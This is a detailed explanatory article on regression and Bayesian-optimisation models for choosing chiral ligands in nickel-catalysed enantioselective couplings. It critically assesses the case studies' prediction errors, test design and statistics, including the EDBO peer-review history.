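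The empty cells matter because an L contains no direct evidence of how ligands and substrates affect each other. The value in any cell is a sum of four terms:

ΔΔG‡ = value for L6 and product 3 + effect of changing the ligand + effect of changing the product + interaction

The column gives the effect of each ligand, and the row gives the effect of each product. The interaction is the part of the result that these two effects don't explain when both ligand and product change, and no reaction in the L changes both. If the interaction were always zero, the ligands would rank in the same order for every product. A ligand that falls 0.5 kcal/mol short of L6 on product 3 would also fall 0.5 short on product 23, giving 0.63 instead of L6's 1.13. The best ligand for the model pair would then be the best for every product, and finding it wouldn't require a predictive model.

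The Utah–UCLA system can predict an interaction because its computed structures contain the ligand and both substrates. The regression learns from the L how features such as crowding around an atom relate to selectivity, and the structures provide the values of those features for the empty cells. This works only if the relation stays the same when both components change.

### Two targets and nine checks

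The team trained its ensemble of five equations, each with four descriptors, on all 52 results, choosing from the 1,251 descriptors for all three structures. Descriptors from reductive elimination alone had worked best in the benchmark but gave inaccurate predictions for new combinations. Gallarati and colleagues suspect that the selectivity-determining step changes with the substrate.

Varying the substrates made the task harder. In the 5 × 2 cross-validation test, the five equations had average RMSEs of 0.29 to 0.32 kcal/mol, compared with 0.18 for the best benchmark model. The ensemble fitted its training data with an MAE of 0.17 and an R² of 0.75.

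The targets were products 16 and 23, which L6 had produced with 78% and 74% e.e. Each differs from the model product on a different side of the new bond. Product 16 comes from an aryl iodide with a pyridine ring, which is a benzene ring with one carbon replaced by nitrogen. Product 23 comes from a styrene oxide with an extra group on its ring.

The ensemble predicted that none of the original 29 ligands would beat L6 for either product, or for four other products from the scope (15, 17, 22 and 26). To check the model, Bucci tested four BiOx and five BiIm ligands from the original set, three of them on product 16 and six on product 23. All nine did worse than L6, as predicted, giving 39% to 71% e.e. The MAE, which excluded one poorly soluble ligand, was 0.16 kcal/mol.

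An error of 0.16 kcal/mol is close to the variation between two runs of the same reaction under slightly different conditions. Lau and colleagues obtained 89% e.e. for product 3 in their first test of L6 and 91% in a photoreactor, a difference equivalent to 0.13 kcal/mol.

Gallarati and colleagues calculate that without a model, chemists would have needed 56 experiments to reach the same conclusion, testing 28 ligands for each of two products. In *AI tool predicts drug-building reactions, speeding discovery*, Potter reports a similar estimate from Bucci, that chemists using a model usually need 5 to 10 reactions instead of 50 to 60.

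Nine checks are weaker evidence than all 56 would be, though. If exactly one of the 28 ligands beats L6 for product 23, six ligands picked at random would miss it 79% of the time. The claim about the untested ligands therefore depends on the model's accuracy, which the nine results support but do not prove.

The prediction was also easy to get right, because a chemist who ignored all interactions and assumed that L6 would stay in first place would have made the same forecast. A better test of the transition-state descriptors would compare their error on the nine reactions with the error of that simple rule, which uses only e.e. values and no quantum chemistry.

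### What SISSO changed

The five equations disagreed about the nine reactions, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.39 kcal/mol, more than the typical error turned out to be. The team therefore trained a second ensemble on descriptors from SISSO (sure independence screening and sparsifying operator). Ouyang, Curtarolo and colleagues (2017), in *SISSO*, developed the method to predict properties of materials from small data sets.

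SISSO lets a linear regression describe non-linear relationships by building new descriptors out of the old ones. Suppose that crowding near the nickel raises the e.e. when the ligand donates electrons strongly and lowers it when the ligand donates them weakly. No single coefficient for crowding can describe this, but a coefficient for crowding multiplied by a charge can. The method has three steps:

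1. The program combines the starting descriptors by addition, multiplication, division, powers, logarithms and similar operations. It keeps only combinations that make physical sense, so it never adds a length to an energy. It then combines the results again. Ten starting descriptors and five two-descriptor operations give about a hundred billion candidates after three rounds.
2. It ranks the candidates by how strongly they correlate with the measured property, and keeps a shortlist.
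3. It tries every combination of a given number of candidates from the shortlist and keeps the one that fits best. To add a descriptor, it looks for candidates that correlate with the errors of the current equation, puts them on the shortlist and makes the whole choice again.

The program needs a shortlist because searching every pair in the full collection can be impractical, as *A high-performance and portable implementation of the SISSO method* (2025) explains. But the shortlist can cause the program to miss the best combination if one part of that combination ranks poorly by itself.

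With so many candidates, there is a serious risk that some will fit the data by chance. Ouyang and colleagues use a formula that limits how many candidates a search can safely consider, based on the number of data points. With 82 materials and five descriptors, they restricted the shortlist to about 200 candidates. For 52 reactions and four descriptors, the same formula and settings would allow only about 64.

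The two ensembles compare as follows, with errors in kcal/mol:

| | Linear descriptors | SISSO descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, training data | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| R², training data | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| MAE, nine test reactions | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| RMSE, nine test reactions | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| R², nine test reactions | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation within the ensemble, nine test reactions | 0.20 to 0.39 | 0.04 to 0.23 |

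SISSO reduced the errors and brought the equations closer together, but it did not change the conclusion that L6 was the best of the 29 ligands for both products. The nine reactions are a weaker test of SISSO than of the linear ensemble, because the team turned to SISSO after seeing how well the linear ensemble had predicted them.

The R² values on the nine reactions look contradictory. Both ensembles predicted the same nine measurements, so under the usual definition the one with the lower RMSE must have the higher R², but it has the lower R². The value of 0.76 is also too high for that definition. The measured results range only from 39% to 71% e.e., or from 0.49 to 1.05 kcal/mol, so an RMSE of 0.18 limits R² to about 0.6.

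R² here is probably the square of the correlation between predicted and measured values. The correlation depends on how closely the points follow some straight line, so errors that shift all the predictions equally don't affect it. Suppose four ligands have measured values of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. A model that predicts 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 has an MAE of 0.2 and a squared correlation of 1. A model that predicts 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0 has an MAE of only 0.1, but its squared correlation is 0.8 because it predicts the same value for both ligands in each pair.

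On this reading, SISSO's predictions were closer to the measured values, but the linear descriptors' predictions correlated better with them, and correlation matters more for choosing a ligand. But nine points are too few to show that the difference is real. A squared correlation of 0.60 from nine points could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.9.

### Sixteen more ligands

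Since nothing in the original set looked better than L6, the team screened 16 further ligands that were accessible in its laboratory. Thirteen were BiOx or BiIm ligands, and three were PyIm ligands, a class absent from the training data. For product 16, the model again predicted no improvement. For product 23, both ensembles ranked three of the new ligands above L6, and Bucci tested them. The predicted e.e. values below are conversions for 25 °C:

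| Ligand | Predicted ΔΔG‡ (kcal/mol) | Measured ΔΔG‡ (kcal/mol) | Predicted e.e. | Measured e.e. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L66 | 1.50 ± 0.18 | 1.47 | 85% | 85% |
| L65 | 1.45 ± 0.33 | 1.06 | 84% | 72% |
| L144 | 1.43 ± 0.21 | 1.02 | 84% | 70% |
| L6, for comparison | | 1.13 | | 74% |

L66 performed almost exactly as the model predicted, raising the e.e. by 11 points. The other two ligands performed slightly worse than L6. Gallarati and colleagues call the gain "modest" and L66 "(marginally) superior", but say chemists had already optimised this reaction extensively. They also note that the improvement of 0.34 kcal/mol is about twice the linear ensemble's MAE on the nine test reactions.

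The improvement matters more to someone who has to purify the product, because it cuts the unwanted enantiomer from 13% of the material (at 74% e.e.) to 7.5% (at 85% e.e.). Recrystallisation can also remove some of the unwanted enantiomer. DeLano and colleagues made the painkiller naproxen with 83% e.e. and raised it to 92% by recrystallising a salt of it, but lost about a quarter of the material.

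All three predictions were too high, and their average error was 0.28 kcal/mol, well above the 0.16 on the nine earlier reactions. Some of this overestimation is expected when ligands are chosen for their high predictions. The highest predictions tend to belong to good ligands and to ligands the model happens to overestimate, so the chosen ligands usually perform slightly worse than predicted. A chemist using such a model should therefore expect results somewhat below its highest predictions, even if its average error is known and small.

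The three ligands also share the same BiIm skeleton and sec-butyl side groups, and differ only in their aryl groups. L66 has tert-butyl groups at positions 3 and 5 of each aryl ring, L65 has a methyl group at position 4, and L144 has a tert-butyl group at position 4. The predictions for the three span 0.07 kcal/mol, whereas the measurements span 0.45. The model identified a promising group of ligands but hardly distinguished between them. It ranked L66 first, with the smallest uncertainty, so a chemist with time for only one experiment would have chosen well by following the ranking, but a lead of 0.05 kcal/mol is much too small to rely on.

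Chemists can partly explain the result in hindsight. Lau and colleagues calculated that, with L6, the radical's benzene ring clashes with an isopropyl group on the ligand in the transition state leading to the minor enantiomer. The new ligands have a slightly larger sec-butyl group there, and product 23 differs from product 3 in that benzene ring. The larger group cannot be the whole explanation, because the weaker ligands L65 and L144 also have it. They lack the tert-butyl group that L6 and L66 have at position 3 of the aryl ring.

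Aryl groups also matter in a related reaction. *Dual Nickel/Photoredox-Catalyzed Regio- and Enantioselective Alkenylation of Epoxides* reports that BiIm ligands with smaller aryl substituents gave lower e.e. in the coupling of styrene oxides with alkenyl bromides. An experienced chemist might therefore have tried L66 without a model.

The result for product 23 also doesn't show whether L66 suits that product in particular or is a better ligand in general. If L66 also beats L6 on the model product, it is a better ligand in general, and the case study has shown that the model can add a useful ligand to the column of the L. If it beats L6 only on product 23, the model has predicted a real interaction between ligand and substrate, which is harder and more valuable.

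### How much one success in three supports

With one success in three attempts, the standard 95% confidence interval for the long-run success rate runs from 1% to 91%. The success is also stronger evidence for the model if few of the 16 ligands could beat L6. If L66 was the only one that could, a chemist picking three at random would have found it 19% of the time, so the model's success would have been fairly unlikely by chance. If four of the 16 could beat L6, three random picks would have included at least one of them 61% of the time.

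Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of the model's performance here. The model correctly predicted whether a ligand would beat L6 in ten of the 12 tests, with nine correct negatives and one correct positive. A rule that always answered "no" would have been right 11 times, but it would have missed L66, the only ligand that did beat L6. Because most ligands perform worse than one that chemists have already optimised, a model for this task has to be judged mainly on whether it finds the rare better ones.

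A correct prediction that no available ligand will work well is still useful, because chemists often can't tell whether a poor result comes from the choice of ligand or from the substrate itself. If they know the substrate is the more likely cause, they can stop screening ligands and change the solvent, redesign the substrate or purify the product by crystallisation.

A false positive, as for L65 and L144, wastes an experiment and perhaps the synthesis of a ligand, but the chemist finds out at once. After a false negative, the chemist misses a better ligand and nobody finds out, because nobody runs the reaction. A model of enantioselectivity alone can also miss a useful ligand because it cannot predict yield. One of DeLano and colleagues' bulkiest chloroesters gave no product with their usual ligand, but a smaller ligand gave a 16% yield with 89% e.e.

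The model predicted that none of the 16 further ligands would beat L6 for product 16, but the margin was small. Its predictions ranged from 0.32 to 1.04 kcal/mol, or roughly 26% to 71% e.e., against 1.24 for L6. The best ligand was therefore only 0.20 below L6, and the model had been off by about 0.4 for two of the three ligands it recommended for product 23. An equally large error in the other direction would put the best ligand ahead of L6. Gallarati and colleagues relied on the prediction and ran no further experiments on product 16.

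## Predicting reactions missing from the training data

All the data in the first case study came from one reaction. A chemist starting work on a new coupling has no such data and can only use other laboratories' measurements of related reactions. In their second case study, Gallarati and colleagues pooled published results from seven nickel reactions to test whether a model trained on some reactions can predict the outcomes of others.

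### Seven published reactions

In all seven reactions, the nickel captures a benzylic radical, whose unpaired electron is on a carbon attached to a benzene ring, and joins it to a second fragment. The reactions differ in how they make the radical. In A, B and C, a light-activated catalyst helps to remove a hydrogen atom from an alkylbenzene. In D and E, the radical comes from an aziridine, a strained three-membered ring that contains a nitrogen atom. In F and G, it comes from a benzylic chloride.

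| Data set | Reaction | Source of the radical | Second partner | Ligands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | Alkylbenzene | Aryl bromide | 25 |
| First | B | Alkylbenzene | Carboxylic acid | 11 |
| First | C | Alkylbenzene | Alkenyl bromide | 4 |
| Second | D | Aziridine | Aryl iodide | 21 |
| Second | E | Aziridine | Alkenyl bromide | 11 |
| Second | F | Benzylic chloride | Heteroaryl iodide | 6 |
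| Second | G | Benzylic chloride | Alkenyl bromide | 8 |

The counts for D–G add up to 46, which matches the article's text. The counts for A–C, taken from a figure, add up to 40, but the total in the text is 38. The figure and the text both have four results for C, so the discrepancy must be in A or B. The original papers don't resolve it. For reaction A, *Enantioselective benzylic C–H arylation via photoredox and nickel dual catalysis* (Cheng, Lu and Lu, 2019) lists seven ligands in its main table and the others in a supplement. For reaction B, *Asymmetric benzylic C(sp3)−H acylation via dual nickel and photoredox catalysis* (Huan, Shu and colleagues, 2021) lists six. The team may have dropped two results before training, or one of the counts may be wrong. A difference of two results would hardly affect the conclusions.

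D and E show why chemists would want a model that covers several reactions. Both use electric current to couple the same type of aziridine with a second partner, but the best class of ligand depended on that partner. With an aryl iodide, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) got the best results, up to 90% e.e., from BiIm ligands (*Nickel/biimidazole-catalyzed electrochemical enantioselective reductive cross-coupling of aryl aziridines with aryl iodides*). With an alkenyl bromide, Hu, Cheng-Sánchez and colleagues (2023) got 92% e.e. from a BOX ligand and moderate results from BiOx and BiIm ligands (*Nickel-Catalyzed Enantioselective Electrochemical Reductive Cross-Coupling of Aryl Aziridines with Alkenyl Bromides*).

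Choosing the wrong ligand class can greatly reduce the e.e. In reaction A, a BiOx ligand gave only 38% e.e., while the best BiIm ligand, L6, gave 90%. L6 later worked best for styrene oxides.

The first data set is easier to model because the alkylbenzene hardly changes and the conditions are similar. In the second set, both partners vary, as do the solvent and the source of electrons that keeps the nickel active. D and E use an electric current, whereas G uses manganese powder. The descriptors cover only the nickel, its ligand and the two fragments, so the regression has no inputs for solvent or electron source.

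### Leaving out one reaction at a time

The team trained an ensemble of four-descriptor equations on each data set, again using the two transition states and the intermediate. It tested the ensembles with leave-one-reaction-out cross-validation, which is stricter than ordinary cross-validation. The ordinary method holds back scattered results, so the training data usually still contain the same reaction with other ligands. For each reaction in turn, the team held back all of its results, retrained the ensemble on the other reactions and predicted the missing results.

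Some of these splits leave very little data for training. Excluding reaction A removes 25 results and keeps only about 15, which is barely enough for an equation with four descriptors, according to the rule of thumb from Santiago and colleagues.

| Errors in kcal/mol | A–C | D–G |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, all reactions in the training data | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| R², all reactions in the training data | 0.88 | 0.74 |
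| MAE, one reaction left out | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.24 ± 0.05 |
| R², one reaction left out | 0.79 ± 0.11 | 0.53 ± 0.27 |

For reactions A–C, leaving out a reaction raised the average error by about two thirds, but the predictions still followed the measured differences well. Reaction C had an MAE of 0.30 kcal/mol, which Gallarati and colleagues call acceptable. But reaction C contributes only four ligands, so one unusually accurate or inaccurate prediction could change that figure substantially.

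The average error for D–G is almost the same, but R² is much lower and varies widely. Gallarati and colleagues report that F and G were the hardest to learn, and attribute this to the choice of ligands in the published work. Chemists had reported F only with BiOx ligands and G only with BOX ligands, but had reported D and E with a wider range of ligand classes.

When F is left out, the only benzylic chlorides in the training data are the eight results from G, all with BOX ligands. The regression then has to predict how benzylic chlorides behave with BiOx ligands with no examples of that combination. It can learn about BiOx ligands from the aziridines and about benzylic chlorides from G, but it has to infer the interaction between the two from the computed structures. This is the same gap as in the L-shaped data of the first case study, except that it involves whole reactions instead of products.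 F also has only six ligands, all of one class. If their results are close together, even small errors will produce a low R².

The leave-one-reaction-out figures may also somewhat overstate how well the system predicts if the team did not choose the descriptors again each time it left out a reaction. New experiments avoid this problem.

### New experiments on D and G

Bucci tested ten ligands in reactions D and G, in 14 combinations of ligand and reaction. In D she tried four BOX and two BiIm ligands, and in G four BiOx, two BiIm and two BOX ligands. The published data for G contained no BiOx or BiIm ligands. The four BOX ligands in D made too little product for a reliable measurement, so ten combinations remained.

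For the usable results, the MAE was 0.29 kcal/mol, the RMSE 0.36 and R² 0.59. With an error of 0.29, the prediction for a ligand that really gives 77% e.e. would be about 65% or 85%. Gallarati and colleagues single out five results:

| Reaction | Ligand | Predicted ΔΔG‡ (kcal/mol) | Measured ΔΔG‡ (kcal/mol) | Measured e.e. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | L3 | 0.85 ± 0.17 | 0.79 | 59% |
| G | L63 | 1.15 ± 0.11 | 1.21 | 77% |
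| G | L66 | 1.03 ± 0.12 | 0.97 | 68% |
| D | L65 | 1.40 ± 0.44 | 0.94 | 67% |
| D | L66 | 1.25 ± 0.30 | 1.73 | 90% |

The most instructive success is the prediction for L3, a BiOx ligand that chemists had developed for reaction F, where it gives 90% e.e. Reaction G replaces the heteroaryl iodide with an alkenyl bromide, and a chemist making that change might well try L3 first. The model predicted a poor result, equivalent to about 62% e.e., and the experiment gave 59%. The simple rule that the best ligand stays the best would have failed here, although it would have correctly predicted the nine test reactions in the first case study. But chemists already had excellent BOX ligands for G, so the prediction did not solve an open problem.

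The three errors shown for G are all 0.06 kcal/mol, far smaller than the model's usual error. If the reported average covers all ten combinations, the five results missing from the table had an average error of about 0.36 kcal/mol.

In D, the model ranked the two BiIm ligands in the wrong order. It predicted that L65 would be more selective than L66 by 0.15 kcal/mol, but L66 was more selective by 0.79, with 90% e.e. against 67% for L65. The wide uncertainties gave some warning, since a difference of 0.15 means little when the equations' predictions differ by 0.3 or 0.4. L66 had also outperformed L65 in the first case study, so a chemist who assumed the same ranking for D would have chosen correctly.

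The aryl groups that distinguish the two ligands are attached to the nitrogen atoms that face away from the nickel. The descriptor that appears most often in the D–G ensemble excludes atoms more than 4.5 ångströms away, so it probably misses most of this difference. But when Cheng and colleagues replaced an isopropyl group in that position with an aryl group, the e.e. in reaction A rose from 25% to 85%. They suggest that the aryl group makes the ligand more rigid. Other descriptors in the ensemble could pick up such an effect indirectly, but evidently not well enough to separate L65 from L66.

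A change in the experimental conditions may also have contributed. The training data for D came from an electrochemical cell, but Bucci followed an earlier procedure that uses manganese powder. Gallarati and colleagues suggest that this change could account for the larger uncertainties. It could explain why the predictions were wrong but not why the equations disagreed, because their predictions depend only on the computed structures and the training data.

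The electron source can affect the e.e. substantially. In reaction E, Hu and colleagues replaced the electric current and the amine that supplied electrons with manganese powder and kept the same BOX ligand. The e.e. fell from 92% to 52%, a change of about 1.2 kcal/mol, or four times the model's average error on the new experiments. They attribute the fall to side reactions through other metal-containing intermediates. The model would predict the same value for both versions because the ligand and substrates are identical. The effect was smaller in reaction G, where replacing manganese with zinc lowered the e.e. from 96% to 90%, as Turro, Wahlman and colleagues (2023) report in *Mechanistic Investigation of Ni-Catalyzed Reductive Cross-Coupling of Alkenyl and Benzyl Electrophiles*.

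### Ligands that make almost no product

The four BOX ligands in reaction D each gave a yield below 10%. Gallarati and colleagues describe this as less than one turnover, meaning that the average nickel atom made less than one molecule of product and so hardly acted as a catalyst. The team reasonably left these ligands out of the error statistics, because an e.e. measured on traces of product is unreliable. The MAE of 0.29 therefore covers only the ligands that worked. A chemist following the model's advice would have got nothing useful from four of the 14 experiments, however accurate the predicted selectivity.

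A better model of enantioselectivity would not solve this problem. If the routes to both enantiomers become a thousand times slower, the yield falls sharply even though their ratio stays the same. The yield also depends on steps outside the comparison between these routes, such as the return of the nickel to its active state, and on side reactions that use up the starting materials.

The published work on D showed that a ligand can be selective and still give little product. Wang and colleagues obtained a low yield when they tried a BOX ligand in their electrochemical version, and a BiOx ligand gave 81% e.e. but less than 5% yield. In a table that records only enantioselectivity, the BiOx ligand looks like a success, with a ΔΔG‡ of about 1.3 kcal/mol.

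Chemists can also model yield, but they need other data and often other descriptors. Wang and colleagues found that BiIm ligands kept the nickel active in their cell while BiOx ligands did not, and suggested that the electron-rich BiIm ligands bind the metal more strongly. The calculated charge on the carbon bridge between a ligand's two rings separated the two classes and correlated well with yield. BiOx ligands had worked in the earlier procedure with manganese, however, so the pattern does not hold for every version of the reaction. A useful yield model for D would therefore need to include the conditions as well as the ligand.

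### The hardest test: reaction H

The team's last test of the D–G ensemble used published results for an eighth reaction, H, which couples an aziridine with a primary alkyl bromide. Both carbons in the new bond in H have four single bonds, whereas in D–G the second partner always joins through a flat carbon that belongs to a ring or a double bond.

Chemists had tested 17 ligands in H. Six were PyIm ligands, a class absent from the training data, and nine were PyOx ligands, which appeared in only one of the 46 training results. The other two were a BiOx and a BOX ligand. Without retraining, the ensemble predicted the 17 results with an MAE of 0.18 kcal/mol, an RMSE of 0.24 and an R² of 0.59. The best ligand for H is L122, a PyIm ligand. The model predicted 1.94 ± 0.31 kcal/mol for it, and the measured value is 1.68, or 89% e.e.

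The error is smaller here than in the new experiments on D and G, which seems odd. One reason may be that reaction H is closer to the training data than its description suggests. D and E, which supply 32 of the 46 training results, use the same kind of aziridine as H. In all three reactions, the aziridine provides the carbon that becomes the centre of handedness, so the part of the structure where the two enantiomers differ was already well represented. The ligands are also partly familiar, because PyOx ligands have an oxazoline ring like those in BiOx and BOX ligands, and PyIm ligands have an imidazoline ring much like those in BiIm ligands. The new parts are the pyridine ring and the alkyl partner.

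Gallarati and colleagues say the known aziridine prompted them to try the model on H. Reaction I, in which the radical comes from a different kind of molecule, lay outside the model's range, so they used another approach for it. The success with H is therefore evidence that the model can transfer to a new ligand class and a new second partner when the source of the radical stays the same. It provides little evidence about reactions in which all three change.

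An MAE of 0.18 could still be unremarkable if the 17 ligands all gave similar results. A simple comparison is with someone who knows the average measured value and guesses it every time. The RMSE of those guesses equals the standard deviation of the measurements. Under the usual definition of R², this follows from the reported figures:

standard deviation = RMSE / √(1 − R²) = 0.24 / √0.41 = 0.37 kcal/mol.

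The model therefore reduces the typical error by about a third, from 0.37 to 0.24. If R² is instead the squared correlation, as seems likely for the first case study, 0.37 is the largest standard deviation that fits the figures, and the improvement is at most a third. But the comparison favors the guesser, because nobody knows the average for a reaction before running it. A guess based on the average of the training data could easily be worse.

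The order of the predictions matters more for choosing a ligand. If 0.59 is a squared correlation, the correlation is 0.77. For normally distributed results, a model with that correlation would put two randomly chosen ligands in the right order about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That would be useful to a chemist with 17 ligands and time to test four or five. With so few ligands, the true squared correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

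H is another example of the problem with yield. Wang and colleagues tried several alkyl halides with their aziridine under the electrochemical conditions of reaction D and detected none of the desired products. Other chemists later made this type of coupling work under different conditions. The model would have predicted the same enantioselectivities in both cases.

### Which step decides the handedness

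The two ensembles rely on different parts of the reaction. For A–C, most of the chosen descriptors come from radical capture and the intermediate that follows it. The most frequent one, found in eight of the ensemble's ten equations, is the angle at the nickel between the ligand's two nitrogen atoms during capture. For D–G, most descriptors come from reductive elimination or radical capture, and few from the intermediate. The most frequent one, also found in eight of ten equations, is the Sterimol width B1 from reductive elimination, measured from a nickel–nitrogen bond.

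Gallarati and colleagues infer that the step that determines selectivity probably changes, with capture setting the ratio of enantiomers in A–C and elimination playing a larger part in D–G. This is reasonable because descriptors of the step that sets the ratio should predict it best.

Earlier work on reactions G, D and B gives this inference little support, because in each case it favours the opposite step from the one the descriptors suggest. For reaction G, Turro and colleagues calculated both steps with DFT for the best BOX ligand. The two transition states for capture differed by 3.0 kcal/mol, somewhat more than the measured enantioselectivity implies. On the main pathway, the reductive elimination that followed had a barrier of only 0.9 kcal/mol. They concluded that capture sets the ratio of enantiomers. Wang and colleagues assumed the same for reaction D when they chose a structure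 for their own regression. For reaction B, by contrast, Huan and colleagues cite a computational study that points to reductive elimination.

This earlier evidence is not conclusive either. Huan and colleagues relied on calculations for a related reaction, and Wang and colleagues did not test their assumption. The calculations on G were specific to BOX ligands, and G supplies only eight of the 46 results in its data set. The D–G ensemble may mostly reflect the aziridine reactions, or a mixture in which the selectivity-determining step varies by ligand. Its many descriptors from radical capture would be consistent with such a mixture.

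Caution is also needed more generally because descriptors from the two steps overlap, as in the benchmark. A descriptor from the elimination step can therefore predict the result well even if the capture step determines it. Which of two such descriptors enters an equation may depend on small differences in how well they fit a few dozen results.

The choice also depends on the descriptors available. For the styrene oxide reaction in the benchmark, the 2021 and 2026 models had already led to different explanations. Wang and colleagues refitted that reaction's results with their own descriptors and obtained a third equation, based on the nickel's charge and its distances from iodine and nitrogen.

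A more direct test would train one model on the capture step alone and another on the elimination step alone for each data set, and compare their errors on reactions left out of training. The team made a similar comparison in the benchmark, though without leaving out whole reactions. DFT calculations of both steps for several ligands in each reaction would be stronger evidence, but they would require much of the computation that the system is meant to avoid. Gallarati and colleagues call for better ways to identify the selectivity-determining step. The model can still be useful when that step is unknown, because its descriptors cover both steps and the regression can draw on either.

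## Choosing ligands for a new reaction

For their third case study, Gallarati and colleagues chose a coupling for which nobody had published an asymmetric version. Arendt and Doyle had described a coupling of this kind in 2015. Reaction I joins a benzylic acetal to an aryl iodide. The acetal's central carbon carries a benzene ring, a hydrogen atom and two methoxy groups (an oxygen with a methyl group attached). The acetal loses one methoxy group and becomes a radical, which the nickel joins to the aryl group to form a chiral ether. The team thanks Borden, a co-author of the styrene oxide work, for earlier work on the asymmetric version, so it was not entirely new to the laboratory.

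The unpaired electron in this radical is on a carbon next to an oxygen, unlike in reactions D–G. The acetals were outside the range of the model trained on those reactions, so its predictions would have been unreliable. The team therefore used a model to decide which ligands to test first, and retrained it after each batch of results.

### How the search picks a ligand

This method, Bayesian optimisation, needs a model that attaches an uncertainty to every prediction. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which rests on the assumption that ligands with similar descriptors give similar results. For each pair of ligands, it turns the distance between their descriptors into a correlation. Suppose that ligands in general give a value of m, with a standard deviation of s, and that one tested ligand gave y. For an untested ligand whose correlation with the tested one is ρ, and ignoring errors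 in the measurement,

prediction = m + ρ(y − m)

uncertainty = s√(1 − ρ²).

If m is 0.6 kcal/mol, s is 0.3 and y is 0.9, a close relative of the tested ligand, with a ρ of 0.9, gets a prediction of 0.87 ± 0.13. A ligand with a ρ of 0.2 gets 0.66 ± 0.29, close to the starting values. With many tested ligands, the two formulas become matrix equations, but the uncertainty still grows with distance from the data.

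A chemist could simply test the ligand with the highest prediction. That search can get stuck among close relatives of the first fairly good ligand, because the predictions for everything else stay near the average. Bayesian optimisation commonly ranks the candidates by expected improvement (EI) instead. This is the average amount by which a ligand would beat the best result so far, where a ligand that fails to beat it counts as zero:

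EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ.

Here μ is the prediction, σ its uncertainty and b the best result so far. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z.

In a made-up example, the best ligand so far gives 0.80 kcal/mol, or 59% e.e., and the chemist can test one of two others:

| | Ligand A | Ligand B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted ΔΔG‡ (kcal/mol) | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.30 |
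| Chance of beating 0.80 | 84% | 43% |
| Chance of beating 1.00 | 0.1% | 20% |
| Expected improvement (kcal/mol) | 0.054 | 0.096 |

Ligand B is the better choice, although its predicted result is below the current best. Ligand A will probably beat the current best, but only slightly. Ligand B is more likely to fall short, which would waste one experiment, but it has a one in five chance of a result that A almost certainly can't reach. Princeton Chemistry, where Doyle's group used to work, describes the method as a balance between exploring the possibilities and exploiting existing data.

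After each batch, the chemist adds the results to the training data, and the software refits the model and ranks the ligands again. Batches save laboratory time but make the search a little less efficient. If a chemist runs five ligands together, the software chooses the fifth without results from the first four.

### How the group tested its optimiser

The search for reaction I used EDBO+, software from Doyle's group. Its predecessor, EDBO (Experimental Design via Bayesian Optimization), appeared in *Nature* in 2021. According to Nature's *Peer Review File*, one of the two referees recommended against publication in the first round. This referee objected that other groups had already published similar algorithms, that all the test reactions used palladium, and that the numbers of possible combinations of conditions were small (3,696, 792 and 1,728). The referee also objected that the team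 had already run every combination in the set of 1,728, so a search could not discover anything. The second referee recommended acceptance and liked an online game in which chemists tried to optimise the same reaction as the software.

The team replied that complete data made a statistical test possible. When every result is known, researchers can restart the search from many random points and measure its average and worst results, whereas a single search among untested reactions shows only one outcome. On six reactions, with 30 simulated searches each, EDBO finished on average 0 to 2 percentage points of yield below the best possible result, while random choice finished 3 to 9 points below it. In the worst runs, the shortfall reached 5 points for EDBO and 17 for random choice. EDBO was clearly better, but as the referee had suspected, random choice did fairly well on some reactions because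 many combinations gave good yields.

The team also added two searches that were too large to check in full. The first covered 180,000 possible combinations of conditions for a Mitsunobu reaction, a common way of replacing the hydroxyl group of an alcohol. EDBO found conditions that gave a 99% yield, compared with 60% for the usual conditions at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. The second covered 312,500 combinations for a deoxyfluorination, which replaces a hydroxyl group with fluorine, and the yield rose from 36% to 69%. Each search tested only about 0.02% of the possibilities. The critical referee still had reservations about the novelty of the algorithm but called the small number of experiments "impressive" and accepted that the tool was useful.

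In the game, the software picked its first batches at random, and their yields were about 15 percentage points lower than those of the chemists' first batches. The software overtook the chemists within three batches of five experiments. Chemists begin with some knowledge of related reactions, and training the model on published results is one way to give the software a similar advantage.

EDBO could optimize for only one goal at a time. *A Multi-Objective Active Learning Platform and Web App for Reaction Optimization*, by Garrido Torres, Lau and colleagues, describes EDBO+, which can optimize for several at once, such as yield and e.e. Chemists can use it through a website without programming, add or remove options during a search, and load earlier data to pre-train the model. After each round, the software reports the average expected improvement to help them decide when to stop.

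Garrido Torres and colleagues tested EDBO+ on the coupling of styrene oxides with aryl iodides, the reaction also used for the benchmark and the first case study of 2026. The search covered 16 ligands, three nickel sources, three solvents, three concentrations, two light sources and the presence or absence of an additive, a total of 1,728 combinations. For one aryl iodide, EDBO+ found conditions that gave an 80% yield with 91% e.e. in 24 experiments. The chemists had run roughly 500 experiments to reach their own conditions, which gave a 63% yield with the same e.e. Garrido Torres and colleagues note that this comparison is not quite fair, because the laboratory did not yet have the best ligand during the early part of the chemists' work. For a second aryl iodide, 15 experiments raised the yield from 47% to 59% and the e.e. from 75% to 77%.

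Nearly all of the gain in both searches was in yield. The new conditions for the second aryl iodide differed from the old ones in nickel source, solvent, concentration and light source as well as ligand. Neither search used pre-training. The tests therefore show that EDBO+ can improve a reaction quickly when it can vary many things, but they provide little evidence on whether it can raise e.e. by changing only the ligand, or whether starting with published data helps.

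### The search for reaction I

The ligand search for Reaction I was of that narrower kind. The team computed structures for 195 ligands, the two-week job described earlier. Testing them all in the lab would take much more work, because only about 47% are on sale and a chemist would have to make the other 100 or so, many of them in several steps.

The team held the solvent, the reductant (the source of electrons) and the temperature fixed because varying them would have multiplied the number of candidates. Three solvents, two reductants and three temperatures would have turned 195 candidates into 3,510.

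Before the first experiment, the team trained the Gaussian process on 250 published results from asymmetric nickel couplings, none of which involved a benzylic acetal. The team has put the data set online so that other chemists can start their own searches from it.

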